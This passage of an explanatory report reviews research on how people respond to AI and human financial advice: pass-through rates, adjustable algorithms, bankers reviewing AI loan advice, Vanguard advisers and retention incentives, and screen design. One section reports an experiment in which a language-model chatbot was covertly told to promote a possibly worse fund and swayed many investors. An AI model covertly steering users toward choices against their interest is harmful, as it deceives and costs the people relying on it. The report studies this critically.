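The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk. That second result is hard to interpret because the two recommendations had similar ratios, so even following them fully would have made little difference. The researchers also had to assume that the products' returns were uncorrelated, because the product list gave no correlations. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the aggressive recommendation had the higher ratio. Since everyone received advice, the experiment can't show whether AI advice is better for a portfolio than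 no advice.

Half the participants also saw a short explanation of how the recommendation balanced return against stability. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and other tests of explanations have used different kinds of text and different tasks.

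Some people resisted the advice because they overrated their own choices. Asked afterwards, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's. Only 3% were right. Those who were wrong changed their portfolios as much as everyone else, but less of the change was toward the advice. They may have formed that opinion only after deciding, to justify their decision.

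The money was imaginary, the bonus was small and participants saw only one recommendation. People might be more careful with a real pension, or might put off changing it. The models are also more than two years old, and newer ones might not differ in the same way. The findings about how people respond may stay valid longer than those about the portfolios, because participants did not know which model the advice came from.

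The results suggest that having the final say reduces the AI's influence on the example household but leaves much of it in place. If one chatbot recommends 80% stock and another recommends 40%, then with a pass-through of 37%, the choice of chatbot moves about $29,600 of a $200,000 portfolio. In either case, the household may feel that it made its own decision. The household would be safer if it settled its target before asking for advice, or asked more than one source and found out why they disagree.

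### Letting people adjust an algorithm

A service can also invite people to change its advice, in the hope that more of them will use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between using their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even only slightly, and they forecast better as a result.

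In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with share prices. They asked 157 students at a German university to forecast the price of an invented share ten times, for up to €1.20 per forecast. The price depended on four published factors and chance. An algorithm made the best possible use of the published information, so the students had no real prospect of beating it. Before starting, each student chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the algorithm's.

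The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups, which differed in how much control they had over the algorithm:

| Control over the algorithm | Chose the algorithm | Average pay of those who chose it | Average pay of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | €10.00 | €9.42 |
| Could change each forecast by up to €5 | 69% | €9.99 | €9.68 |
| Could choose how much weight it gave to investor sentiment | 58% | €10.11 | €9.60 |

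Use of the algorithm rose by 25 percentage points when students could adjust its forecasts, even though they could change them by only about 5% of the average share price. Their adjustments averaged €2.11, which made the forecasts very slightly less accurate and reduced the students' pay by about one cent.

Whether adjustments are worth allowing depends on how much they cost compared with the benefit of the added use. Suppose a share *u₀* of people use an algorithm they can't adjust and a larger share *u₁* use one they can. If using the algorithm is worth *B* more than deciding alone, and adjustments cost each user *k* on average, then allowing them pays if

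(u₁ − u₀) × B > u₁ × k

In the group without any control, students who chose the algorithm earned €1.03 more than those who didn't. The added use was therefore worth about €0.26 per student (0.25 × €1.03), while the adjustments cost less than €0.01. Users' adjustments could have wiped out 36% of the algorithm's advantage before the losses cancelled the gain from added use.

The same rule can apply to the household's $12,000 sale. Suppose a service lets clients sell up to $2,000 more or less than it recommends. A household that sells only $10,000 will hold 61% stock, and if stock then falls by 30%, it will lose $600 more than planned. A household that sells nothing will lose $3,600 more than planned.

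If clients behaved like the students, 44% would accept a fixed recommendation and 69% an adjustable one. The average unplanned loss in a crash would be about $2,020 (0.56 × $3,600) with the fixed recommendation and about $1,530 with the adjustable one, even if everyone who accepted the adjustable one sold $2,000 too little.

The answer changes if most clients would have accepted the advice anyway. If the option to adjust raises acceptance only from 90% to 95%, the average unplanned loss increases from $360 to $750, again assuming everyone sells $2,000 too little. A service could therefore offer adjustments mainly to clients who have turned down a recommendation, and keep the permitted range narrow.

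The case for letting people adjust an algorithm's inputs is less clear. The 14-point rise in use among students who could choose the weight on sentiment might have been due to chance. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want control over the result and that influence over the process isn't enough. Their data don't establish this, because the 11-point gap between the two groups with some control could also have been due to chance. The researchers had also told students that sentiment mattered less than the other factors, which may have made choosing its weight feel unimportant.

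Inputs matter more in real financial advice than in this experiment. The students knew nothing that the algorithm didn't, so their changes could hardly improve its forecasts. But a household may know things the software doesn't, such as that it needs $15,000 for a new roof or that one partner is about to stop working. If the household can enter these facts, the software can recalculate the whole recommendation, whereas a household that can change only the size of the sale has to guess the right amount.

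A service could allow both kinds of change but record them separately. The money for the roof should affect every recommendation until the household has paid for the work. If the client prefers to sell $10,000 this time because $12,000 feels like too much, that preference should not change the target or the next recommendation.

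## Placing a human adviser between the AI and the client

A human adviser can correct the software's recommendation or reassure the client about it. A household may not think to tell the software about its $15,000 roof, but an adviser who talks to the family can find out and change the recommendation before it reaches them. An adviser can also leave the recommendation as it is and help the household accept it, or stay with it after a bad year.

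An adviser can be good at correcting the AI's advice and poor at reassuring clients, or the reverse, so each skill needs its own test. Correction should improve the advice, while reassurance should change what clients do with it. Reassurance also makes clients more likely to follow bad advice, so a well-liked adviser who misses a mistake can do more harm than software the client would have ignored.

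### Bankers who review an AI's advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, measured both jobs at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans, which pay high interest but lose money if the borrower defaults. The researchers used real loans from a lending platform and already knew which borrowers had repaid.

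The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans to predict default from seven facts, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans not used in training. For the pure AI advice, the network rated each loan's risk on a seven-level scale and recommended investing if that had a higher expected payoff than keeping the money.

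Twenty-seven bankers produced the reviewed advice. Each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. The researchers hid the AI's recommendation on whether to invest so that the bankers would not simply copy it. The bankers had the final say and could earn €10 for a correct recommendation. Seeing the rating raised their agreement with the AI about whether to invest from about 58% to 70%.

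The reviewed advice was on average three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise quality, but with only 27 bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of two. There is no sign that the bankers improved the advice. By the override rule, a review that corrects no more recommendations than it spoils is worthwhile only if the mistakes it fixes would have cost clients more than the ones it introduces.

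The bankers, though, saw only the same seven facts as the AI and never met the borrowers. An adviser who has found out about the roof can add information the AI doesn't have.

### How customers responded

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two of the bank's branches. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep. They decided once without advice and once with it, and had at least a one-in-ten chance of receiving the real payoff from one of their decisions. The researchers dropped seven people who had given the same answer throughout, which left 130 in three randomly assigned groups:

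| Adviser named to the customer | Advice the customer received | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | The AI's own | 45 |
| A banker working with an AI | The bankers' most common answer for each loan | 42 |
| A banker | The same bankers' advice, with no mention of the AI | 43 |

Each set of advice was right about seven of the ten loans. They disagreed about whether to invest in two of the loans, because the bankers had fixed one of the AI's mistakes and made a new one.

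The cleanest comparison uses the four loans on which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice. This is how often customers' decisions matched it:

| Adviser named | Before seeing the advice | After |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| A banker working with an AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

The advice had no net effect on agreement when it came from an AI, but it raised agreement by about 14 points when a banker's name was on it. Across all ten loans, involving a banker raised agreement by 15.5 points (95% confidence interval: about 6 to 25) after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers.

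The increase was 21.3 points for loans with a risk rating above "moderate" and 9.4 points for the others, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The 12-point gap between the two estimates has a standard error of about nine points if they are independent, so the experiment can't establish that people want a human mainly when a decision is frightening.

Yang and colleagues also report that customers who heard about a banker received payoffs about 45% higher than those who heard only about an AI. This figure overstates the gain because it comes from the logarithm of the payoffs, which gives enormous weight to losing everything. If eight more customers in every hundred had kept their €100 instead of losing it, that alone would produce the 45% but raise the average payoff by only €8.

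Across all three groups, the average payoff was €115 before the advice and €111 after it. The advice steered customers away from some defaults, but also from a loan that would have turned €100 into €231. Ten loans are too few to judge the quality of the advice. The experiment is much better evidence that the banker made people follow the advice than that the advice made them richer.

### Why a banker's involvement persuades people

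Yang and colleagues suggest that people may be persuaded by the content and likely accuracy of advice, or by something else, such as how comfortable they feel with its source. The researchers think comfort explains most of the banker's influence. Customers followed the advice about as often when they were told only about a banker as when they were told about a banker and an AI. If they had valued the combination of human and machine, the pair should have been more persuasive than the banker alone.

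This is evidence against one explanation, but it leaves others open. Customers may have thought that a banker knew more than an AI. Both banker groups also read in their descriptions that the banker's commission was designed to ensure advice in the customer's own financial interest. The AI group read nothing comparable, so some of the effect may have come from the promise about pay.

The researchers ran a follow-up experiment online in the summer of 2024 and analyzed data from 87 German speakers. They left out the promise, gave everyone identical advice and told them it was right about 70% of the time. Involving a banker still raised agreement with the advice by 7.1 points, less than half the increase at the bank. The drop could be due to chance, and the online participants were younger and had less money at stake. Even so, the result shows that a human can have some effect without any promise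 about pay.

Before they learned the 70% figure, participants guessed how often each kind of adviser would be right. On average, they guessed 65% for a banker, 69% for an AI and 76% for a banker working with an AI. Yang and colleagues give the higher expectations for the pair little weight because adjusting for participants' guesses barely changed the result.

That check is weaker than it sounds. Participants made their guesses before the random assignment, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. Adjusting for those beliefs would hardly change the difference between the groups, even if confidence in the pair had caused all of it. A better test would be whether the people who expected the most from the pair also responded the most to it.

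The direct evidence for comfort as an explanation comes from questions participants answered at the end of the experiment, after making their decisions. People who had been unsure of their own choices reported feeling more comfortable relying on the advice when a banker was involved, and those who felt more comfortable followed it more. Confident people showed no such pattern. However, the researchers tested four other explanations as well, and some participants may have said they felt comfortable because they had already followed the advice. Comfort is a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weak.

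### If the reviewed advice were worse

A banker who makes advice more persuasive can help customers even without improving it, as long as the advice is good enough. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right and *f* the share of final decisions that match them. If a customer can only invest or not invest, and matches right and wrong advice equally often, then

share of right decisions = f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a)

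The second term covers customers who go against a wrong recommendation. If the advice is right 70% of the time and customers match it at the rates from the four identical loans, they make the right decision 57.3% of the time when the advice comes from an AI and 61.7% when a banker is involved. This gain of about four points occurs even though the banker corrects none of the advice.

That gain over the AI alone would disappear if the accuracy of the reviewed advice fell by 7.5 points, to about 62.5%. The test of the 27 bankers could not rule out a drop of eight points, which would be enough to erase it. If the advice were wrong more often than right, each additional customer who followed it would make the results worse.

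The cost of a mistake matters too. Suppose software wrongly recommends that a household like the example one hold 80% stock, and the adviser passes this on. Each household that follows the advice will lose an extra $12,000 if stock falls 30%. At the rates in the experiment, about 79 of 100 households would follow the adviser, compared with 68 for the software alone. The adviser's involvement would therefore cost the group another $132,000 if stock fell that far.

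Advisers can also introduce their own errors. In a survey experiment, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) found that professional advisers strongly projected their own portfolios onto their clients, although older and more experienced advisers did so less. An adviser who owns mostly stock might raise the household's 60% stock target, and the household would probably accept the change more readily than if software had proposed it.

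For this reason, a firm should put an adviser's name only on advice the adviser has checked, and it should keep measuring whether the checks help. If the adviser only forwarded the software's proposal, the client should know that.

### Vanguard's advisers and the clients who stayed

Human advisers did almost nothing to correct the software's plans in the hybrid service that Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) studied in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*. They followed about 50,000 clients between 2014 and 2018. The service was Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, where Rossi and Utkus found large changes to clients' portfolios. The advisers explained the software's plan and helped with matters such as taxes and debt. A client's portfolio hardly depended on which adviser they had.

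Vanguard matched new clients with advisers who had room for them and were free at a suitable time, which made the assignment close to random. Clients of different advisers had similar wealth, investments and past returns, and differed in age by only about a year on average. So if one adviser's clients stayed longer than another's, the adviser was the likely reason.

The researchers rated advisers by the share of their clients who remained in the service. For each client, they calculated the rating from the adviser's other clients, so that the client's own decision could not affect it. They classed advisers above the median as high-retention. After three years, 90.6% of high-retention advisers' clients were still in the service, compared with 86.8% of low-retention advisers' clients.

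The table shows the share of clients who quit each month:

| Client's average return since joining | Low-retention adviser | High-retention adviser | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.442% | 0.335% | 24% |
| Negative | 0.620% | 0.432% | 30% |
| All clients | 0.473% | 0.346% | 27% |

The extra benefit after poor returns could be due to chance in these figures, but it is clear when the researchers use the previous month's return instead. After a losing month, the quit rate rose from 0.447% to 0.584% among clients of low-retention advisers, but only from 0.345% to 0.353% among clients of high-retention advisers.

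### A model of the decision to leave

A good adviser might keep clients by giving them more confidence in the software or by making the service more pleasant to use. The researchers built a model to separate these effects. The model is easiest to follow in its simple version, which appears in *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the study.

Clients begin with a belief, *m₀*, about how much more the service will earn each year than they would earn without it. After a year they see the actual difference, *y*, and update their belief:

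updated belief = [τ₀ ÷ (τ₀ + τ)] × m₀ + [τ ÷ (τ₀ + τ)] × y

Here *τ₀* measures how confident the client was at the start, and *τ* measures how informative one year's result is. Both are precisions (one divided by the variance). If *τ* is 1, a client with a *τ₀* of 4 is as confident as someone who has already seen four years of results.

The client also needs the service to earn an extra return, *φ*, to make up for the ongoing discomfort or bother of using it. Leaving aside chance events in the client's life, the client quits if *φ* exceeds the updated belief.

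Suppose the example household expects the service to earn 2% a year more than it would earn by itself, and has an ongoing cost of 1%. The service then does 10 points worse in its first year. If the adviser has explained little, and *τ₀* is 4, the updated belief is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × (−10%) = −0.4%

This is below 1%, so the household quits. If the adviser has given it much more confidence, and *τ₀* is 19, the updated belief is

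0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × (−10%) = 1.4%

The household stays, although it expected the same return at the start and had the same bad year. The break-even value of *τ₀* is 11. An adviser could also keep the less confident household by lowering *φ*, but *φ* would have to fall to −0.4%, meaning that the household enjoys the service enough to accept a slightly lower return.

In the model, *y* compares the service with the client's alternative. If stocks fall 30% and the client's own portfolio would have fallen just as far, *y* is zero and the loss is no reason to quit. Real clients may well react to the loss itself, and the researchers' tests are based on whether returns were below zero, not on whether the service did worse than the alternative. An adviser who explains the difference corrects a mistake in the client's reasoning, which is more useful than telling the client not to worry.

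The 2023 draft estimated that high-retention advisers made clients about 23% less likely to quit in calm markets, and experienced clients about 21% less likely to quit. Because experienced clients hardly reacted to market falls in that analysis, Greig and colleagues inferred that these clients had made up their minds about the software. They therefore attributed the 21% reduction mostly to a lower ongoing cost.

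The 2025 version estimates the two reductions at 24% and 23%, but its evidence undermines that argument. Long-standing clients of low-retention advisers were about 30% more likely to quit after a losing month than after a good one, which suggests they had not made up their minds. The newer version instead estimates a fuller model in which clients also consider what they might learn by staying. The simple formula omits this reason for uncertain clients to wait.

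In the fuller model, Greig and colleagues estimate that high-retention advisers gave clients as much confidence as about 20 years of results would, compared with 12 years for low-retention advisers. With the household's numbers, 12 years would be barely enough to make it stay. High-retention advisers also provided an ongoing benefit worth an extra 0.3% a year, about the same as the service's fee.

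### How much reassurance is worth

According to the model, moving from a low-retention to a high-retention adviser is worth as much as a one-time payment of 9.6% of the client's wealth, or $19,200 for the example household. About nine-tenths of this value comes from the ongoing benefit and very little from greater confidence.

The estimate is hard to believe. In the model, a year in the service is worth about 7% of the client's wealth, even with a low-retention adviser. About 2.5 percentage points reflect the higher returns that clients earned than people investing on their own, and nearly 5 points are for benefits unrelated to returns. The household would get about $14,500 a year in value from a service that costs it $600.

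A likely reason is that the model's estimate of value is based on how rarely people quit. Clients are counted as valuing the service highly even if they just never got round to leaving, or if the adviser talked them out of a sensible decision to leave. Although the finding that some advisers keep more clients is solid, the dollar value of keeping them is not well established.

Meeting records show that high-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for the others. They arranged most of the extra meetings themselves, beyond the check-ins that Vanguard required, mainly in normal times. When markets fell, low-retention advisers spent more time with clients than high-retention advisers did, apparently too late to keep some of those clients.

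Clients of low-retention advisers also spent about 16% more time on the service's website. When they left, they more often mentioned wanting to manage their own money or disagreeing with the investment method, while clients who left high-retention advisers more often mentioned cost and performance. This suggests that explaining the plan early helps, although advisers who arrange more meetings may also be better at their jobs in other ways.

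### The adviser's cost and conflicts of interest

InvestmentNews' *Despite the hype, future of advice is hybrid* lists the price of Vanguard's all-digital service as 0.20% a year and the hybrid one as 0.30%. At those prices, a human adviser costs the example household roughly $200 a year. The median client in the study, who had about $479,000 in the service, would pay $479 for about the same two hours of meetings.

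The adviser's reassurance might need to have only a small effect to justify the household's $200 fee. Suppose the household holds $120,000 of stock, which falls by 30%. If it sells in a panic and stays out until prices have fully recovered, it misses a gain of $36,000. The household breaks even on the fee if the adviser lowers the chance of such a sale by a little over half a percentage point a year.

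High-retention advisers lowered a client's chance of quitting by about 1.5 percentage points a year. But a client who leaves the service doesn't necessarily sell anything, and one who keeps the same funds and saves the fee may be better off. The reduction would be worth $200 only if more than about a third of the prevented departures would have led to a panic sale that costly. The study also compares better advisers with worse ones, not with having no adviser, so it can't show what the household would lose by choosing the digital service. Both this study and the German experiment used software that couldn't hold a conversation, so they don't show whether a chatbot could now do some of the reassuring for less money.

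Advisers may also have their own reasons to keep a client. The SEC (2025), the American securities regulator, found that from August 2020 to December 2023 Vanguard rewarded advisers with bonuses, raises and sometimes promotions for getting clients to join its hybrid service and stay in it. Some of the company's documents said that the advisers received no additional compensation. InvestmentNews' *SEC orders Vanguard, Empower to pay more than $25M over failures* traces the incentive to performance reviews that counted enrolling and retaining clients. Vanguard paid a $19.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the money went into a fund for clients from that period.

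The study's data end in 2018, so the case doesn't show that the advisers in the study had the same incentives. Still, the study's measure of a good adviser is client retention, which Vanguard later rewarded. One author works at Vanguard, which has a financial interest in retention. According to a table in the study, a high-retention adviser is worth an extra 0.16% of a client's assets in future fees. The service managed $115 billion in February 2019, according to *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*. If half of that money moved from low-retention to high-retention advisers, the company would gain about $92 million.

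The conflict is milder than an incentive to sell expensive funds, because the portfolios were mostly cheap index funds. But an adviser whose bonus depends on keeping clients has a reason to talk them out of leaving even when they would be better off without the service, whatever the adviser's legal duty. A firm can reduce the problem by removing retention from bonuses and checking instead whether clients' portfolios still fit their circumstances. Before signing up, a client can ask whether the adviser earns more if the client stays.

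Correction and reassurance can also conflict during a crash. If the plan calls for buying stock just after one partner has become unemployed, an adviser intent on keeping the couple calm may urge them to go ahead, and they will be more likely to listen to the adviser than to software. The adviser therefore needs to check for such changes before encouraging them.

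## Designing the screen on which advice appears

A household with the final say over its $12,000 sale makes that decision on a screen someone else designed. One app might show the sale beside a large green button and put "keep my current mix" three menus away. Another might list both options side by side. The household's legal rights are the same in both apps, but it will probably turn down more sales in the second.

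*Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance* (Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral, 2026), a review of 114 publications, separates reliance from trust, which is a belief about the system, and uses "calibration" for how well trust matches what the system can do. A friendly screen may raise both trust and reliance whether the advice is good or bad. So to show that a design improves decisions, an experiment has to include some bad advice or score people's choices against a known right answer.

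### Asking for the client's own answer first

Before showing the software's recommendation, a service can ask what the household would do. The household then has its own view to compare with the advice, and the service can record how much the advice changed that view. But people get attached to their first answer, even when it is a bad one.

Everyone in the Korean pension experiment chose a portfolio before seeing the AI's, so we can't tell from the results whether people would have followed the advice more closely if they had seen it first. Choi and colleagues found that people whose first portfolio was less efficient than the AI's changed it more, but didn't end up significantly closer to the recommendation.

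For rebalancing, asking the household to guess the size of the sale is of little use, because the size is simple arithmetic. Asking about large expenses or changes in income is more useful, because the answers can change the right trade. If the household enters its $15,000 roof expense and sets that money aside in cash, $185,000 remains. The 60% stock target is then $111,000, so the household should sell $21,000 of stock instead of $12,000. A household that sees the $12,000 figure first may approve it and remember the roof later.

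If most clients answer the question in two seconds, they are probably clicking through it, and their answers are of little use. It is also a bad sign if clients defend their first answer when the advice corrects a plain mistake.

### What the screen fills in for the client

Preselected options save effort, and many people also read them as recommendations. *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a robo-adviser's questionnaire collects information, but its sliders, projections and default allocations also suggest to clients what kind of investor they are. If a risk slider starts at 7 out of 10, a client with no firm view may conclude that 7 is normal.

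The best-known evidence on defaults comes from American workplace pensions. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that had begun enrolling new employees automatically. Many of them kept both the preset contribution rate and the preset fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination.

That default took effect if employees did nothing. A pre-filled amount on an approval screen has less influence, because the household still has to press a button. The French savers in Bianchi and Brière's study had ready-made trades to approve but ignored about half of their rebalancing alerts in normal times.

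A firm can measure how much its defaults influence clients by varying them at random. Suppose half of its new clients see a slider that starts at 50% stock, and the other half see one that starts at 70%. If the groups choose 56% and 64% on average, the 20-point difference in starting position has shifted the average choice by 8 points, or 40% of the difference. On a $200,000 portfolio, that is $16,000 moved for reasons unrelated to the client. A gap that large suggests that many clients don't have a settled view. The firm could then show the slider without a starting position, or ask how many dollars the client could stand to lose.

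### Showing past performance

Past returns shown next to a proposal to rebalance nearly always make the trade look unwise, even though they seem like neutral information. The fund to sell is usually the one that has done best. If the household's screen shows stock up 29% and bonds flat, selling stock looks foolish, but the rise is the reason for the sale.

Showing the software's own record has a different weakness, because the firm can choose which record to show. Suppose a firm runs ten equally good models whose yearly returns differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of five percentage points around their shared average. In a typical year, the best of the ten will beat that average by about 7.7 points. If the firm displays only that model's record, the client learns nothing about skill, even though every number on the screen is accurate.

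Mahmud, Islam and Krishnan (2025), in *Human-Robo-advisor collaboration in decision-making*, ran an experiment with 334 people. The participants made decisions about investing in stocks, according to RIT's *Mahmud publishes in 'Decision Support Systems'* (2025). They tended to rely on the robo-adviser, but how much depended on what they learned about its performance and on whether its advice was worded in terms of gains or losses.

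After the experiment, the researchers used thematic analysis to sort what people said into recurring themes, then ran further quantitative tests. They found that people gave the robo-adviser three roles in their decisions, and they identified four types of user by how they combined its advice with their own judgement. They also sorted the influences on acceptance by whether they encouraged or discouraged it, and by whether they came from the person or the algorithm.

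Because users differ so much, an average effect can hide opposite reactions. A performance record that reassures one client may lead another to abandon the service after a poor quarter. A change in how much clients rely on the advice also doesn't show that they invested better.

If clients use the software more after good quarters and less after bad ones, the display is probably leading them to chase luck. It would be more useful to show them how often the software let their asset mix drift more than five percentage points from its target. Clients use the software to prevent such drift, and a few years of records are enough to check whether it does.

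### Describing the sale as a gain or a loss

If stocks fall by 30%, the household will have $164,000 with the sale and $160,400 without it. The screen could instead show losses of $36,000 with the sale and $39,600 without it. The difference is $3,600 either way, but that is about 2% of the balances and 9% of the losses, so the sale looks about four times as important when the screen shows losses. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, may widen the gap.

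Bizer and Filiz note that a firm can present a robo-adviser in the same two ways, as a source of gains relative to risk or as a way to avoid losses.

Wording doesn't always have a measurable effect. In *Differences in Investment Behavior*, 165 Americans judged scenarios in which a static robo-adviser, a conversational one or a human used positive or negative wording. Neither the wording nor the type of adviser significantly affected trust or perceived risk. But with six combinations of wording and adviser and so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and reading a scenario is different from investing.

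For the $12,000 sale, a balanced screen could show that selling will avoid a $2,400 loss if the stock falls 20% and give up a $2,400 gain if it rises 20%. The firm can test different wordings on randomly chosen groups of clients. If many more clients approve the sale under one version, the wording is influencing their decisions.

### Filling in a form or having a conversation

Most early robo-advisers used forms. *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (Hildebrand and Bergner, 2020) compared these forms with chatbots in four studies. This was two years before ChatGPT, when chatbots mostly selected from prepared replies. Hildebrand and Bergner expected people to warm to the chatbots because, like a person, they took turns and gave small acknowledgements such as "Got it!"

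People trusted the chatbots more, in the sense of feeling at ease with them, and thought better of the firm's intentions. The conversation also made them more likely to accept the recommended portfolio, even when it was objectively wrong or carried higher yearly fees.

A recent experiment at the University of Bayreuth measured this risk with a modern language model. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people online to choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Each investor first decided how much of 100 units of income to put into a fund in each of six periods. The researchers then revealed the fees. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For an investment of *x* units per period,

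final value = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The growth term is the same for both funds, so market growth doesn't affect which one is better. An investor who puts in 50 units does better with A, because 48 × 0.91 is 43.68 and 44 × 0.97 is 42.68. At 100 units, B is better, with 91.18 compared to 89.18 for A. The two are equal at about 66.7 units.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers told it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, and didn't tell investors about this instruction. When they asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice came mainly from the instruction. Human advisers earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund they were promoting.

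Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. These were the shares with advice:

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person without professional training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-described financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot's pass-through was therefore about 53%, compared with 31% for the untrained people. The professionals' rate was closer to the chatbots', but only 200 investors dealt with professionals, so that figure is less certain.

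Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. They knew that their choice would affect whether another participant, who represented the bank, received a bonus, but they didn't know which fund would trigger it. A notice such as "we earn more if you choose Fund B" might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

Being good at the task offered limited protection against bad advice. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund on their own, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

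However, according to the fee formula, choosing the wrong fund cost investors less than nine pence on average, so they had little reason to check the arithmetic. People might be harder to mislead about a real pension.

Most investors sent the chatbot only one message, so back-and-forth probably doesn't explain much of its influence. Its arguments may matter more. A language model that rated the conversations for persuasiveness gave the chatbots an average of 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7. But investors knew whether they were dealing with an AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of the words.

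Whether a more persuasive adviser helps depends on how often it promotes the better fund. If *a* is that share, replacing one adviser or screen with another improves choices when

a × (extra people who follow good advice) > (1 − a) × (extra people who follow bad advice)

Compared with the untrained people, the bank's chatbot led 9.9 more investors in 100 to follow good advice and 13.6 more to follow bad advice. It therefore produces better choices only if it promotes the better fund more than 58% of the time. Below 52%, investors would do better with no advice.

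Customer ratings are a poor way to detect bad recommendations. Investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could trigger a review, but they put more weight on checking the products themselves. Under this check, a firm could not recommend a fund when an equivalent one always leaves the client better off, unless the firm documents a reason specific to that client.

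### Names and other human-like features

A name or a chatty manner can make software easier to trust, but it may also make people reluctant to ask for help. *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2023) tested this in two trading experiments with real payments, which measured the habit of selling winning investments more readily than losing ones. In the first experiment, access to a robo-adviser weakened the habit, mainly because people became more willing to sell at a loss.

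The second experiment compared two robo-advisers that gave the same advice. One had a name and answered typed questions such as "Can you help me?", while the other was a button that displayed the recommendation. People given the human-like version asked for advice less often and made the mistake more often. When both versions sent their advice automatically, the difference disappeared.

Back and colleagues think that asking something human-like for help can make people feel incompetent or dependent. A simpler possibility is that typing a question takes more effort than clicking a button. Automatic advice removes both obstacles, so the result fits either explanation. Either way, the remedy for the household is to show the 66% and the proposed sale without waiting for a question.

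Other evidence gives little reason to make software seem human. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found no overall preference between a human adviser and a robo-adviser called FinBot. It cites earlier work by Hodge and colleagues, who found that people facing complex tasks preferred human advisers to have names and robo-advisers not to.

In the study of 165 Americans, people with low financial literacy trusted robo-advisers more. If a human-like design mainly wins over the clients least able to spot a mistake, its popularity is a reason for concern. A firm should also worry if clients chat with the assistant often but look at its recommendations less.

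### Accepting, changing and refusing

Every extra step gives people another chance to give up. If 5% of people drop out at each step, a one-step action loses 5 people in 100 and a five-step action loses about 23. If an app requires one tap to approve a sale and five to refuse it, some people who wanted to refuse will approve the sale instead, or give up and keep getting the same request.

Making advice easier to accept doesn't always improve decisions, as the extra trading by well-diversified clients of the Indian brokerage showed. But making advice easy to change can persuade people who would otherwise refuse it, as happened with the German students who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts.

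The number of steps should depend on how much a mistake would cost, not on which answer the firm prefers. In a retirement account, the household could accept or refuse the $12,000 sale with one tap. In a taxable account, it could see the $600 tax bill before confirming. Raising the target from 60% to 80% stock should require more steps, perhaps including a day's wait, because a mistake in the target would cost more than a mistake in a single trade.

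A firm can check its own logs for signs of trouble. Clients who start to refuse a recommendation but give up partway, or who reverse a trade within a week, may not have made the choice they wanted. Approvals that take only a second or two suggest that clients have stopped reading.

### Two screens for the same sale

Here are two ways to present the household's sale. Each leaves the household free to accept, change or reject it.

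| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Your portfolio is off track" | "Stock is at 66%. Your target is 60%." |
| Question before the advice | None | "Do you expect any large expense or change in income?" |
| Amount to sell | $12,000, fixed | $12,000, or a new figure if the answer changes it |
| Reason given | Lose $36,000 instead of $39,600 if stock falls 30% | The effect if stock rises or falls 20%, and any tax |
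| To accept | One tap | An answer and one tap |
| To change the amount | Phone the service | Type another figure |
| To refuse | Four further pages | One tap |

Everything on Screen A is true, and the household can still say no. But Screen A gives the household no practical way to report the roof, so the household will probably either sell $12,000 or do nothing. Screen B would lead it to the $21,000 sale it needs.

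Screen A could still be the better choice for some groups of clients. Suppose 100 households get the message, and 20 of them have news that calls for a different trade. With Screen A, 90% of households accept the proposal, so 72 make the right trade and 18 make the wrong one. With Screen B, 75% of the 80 households without news make the proposed sale, and 80% of the 20 with news report it and make the corrected trade. Screen B therefore produces 76 right trades, although far fewer households accept the original $12,000 sale.

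If only five households in 100 had news, Screen A would produce about 86 right trades and Screen B about 75. With these invented rates, Screen B does better only when more than about 16% of households know something the software doesn't. A firm can estimate that share by asking a random sample of clients before it designs the screen.

The firm can also try a version that keeps Screen B's question and equal choices but drops whatever makes people without news give up. Practice accounts with a known right trade would be a good place to test it, since nobody would lose money on a deliberately bad recommendation.

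## Choosing what the system explains

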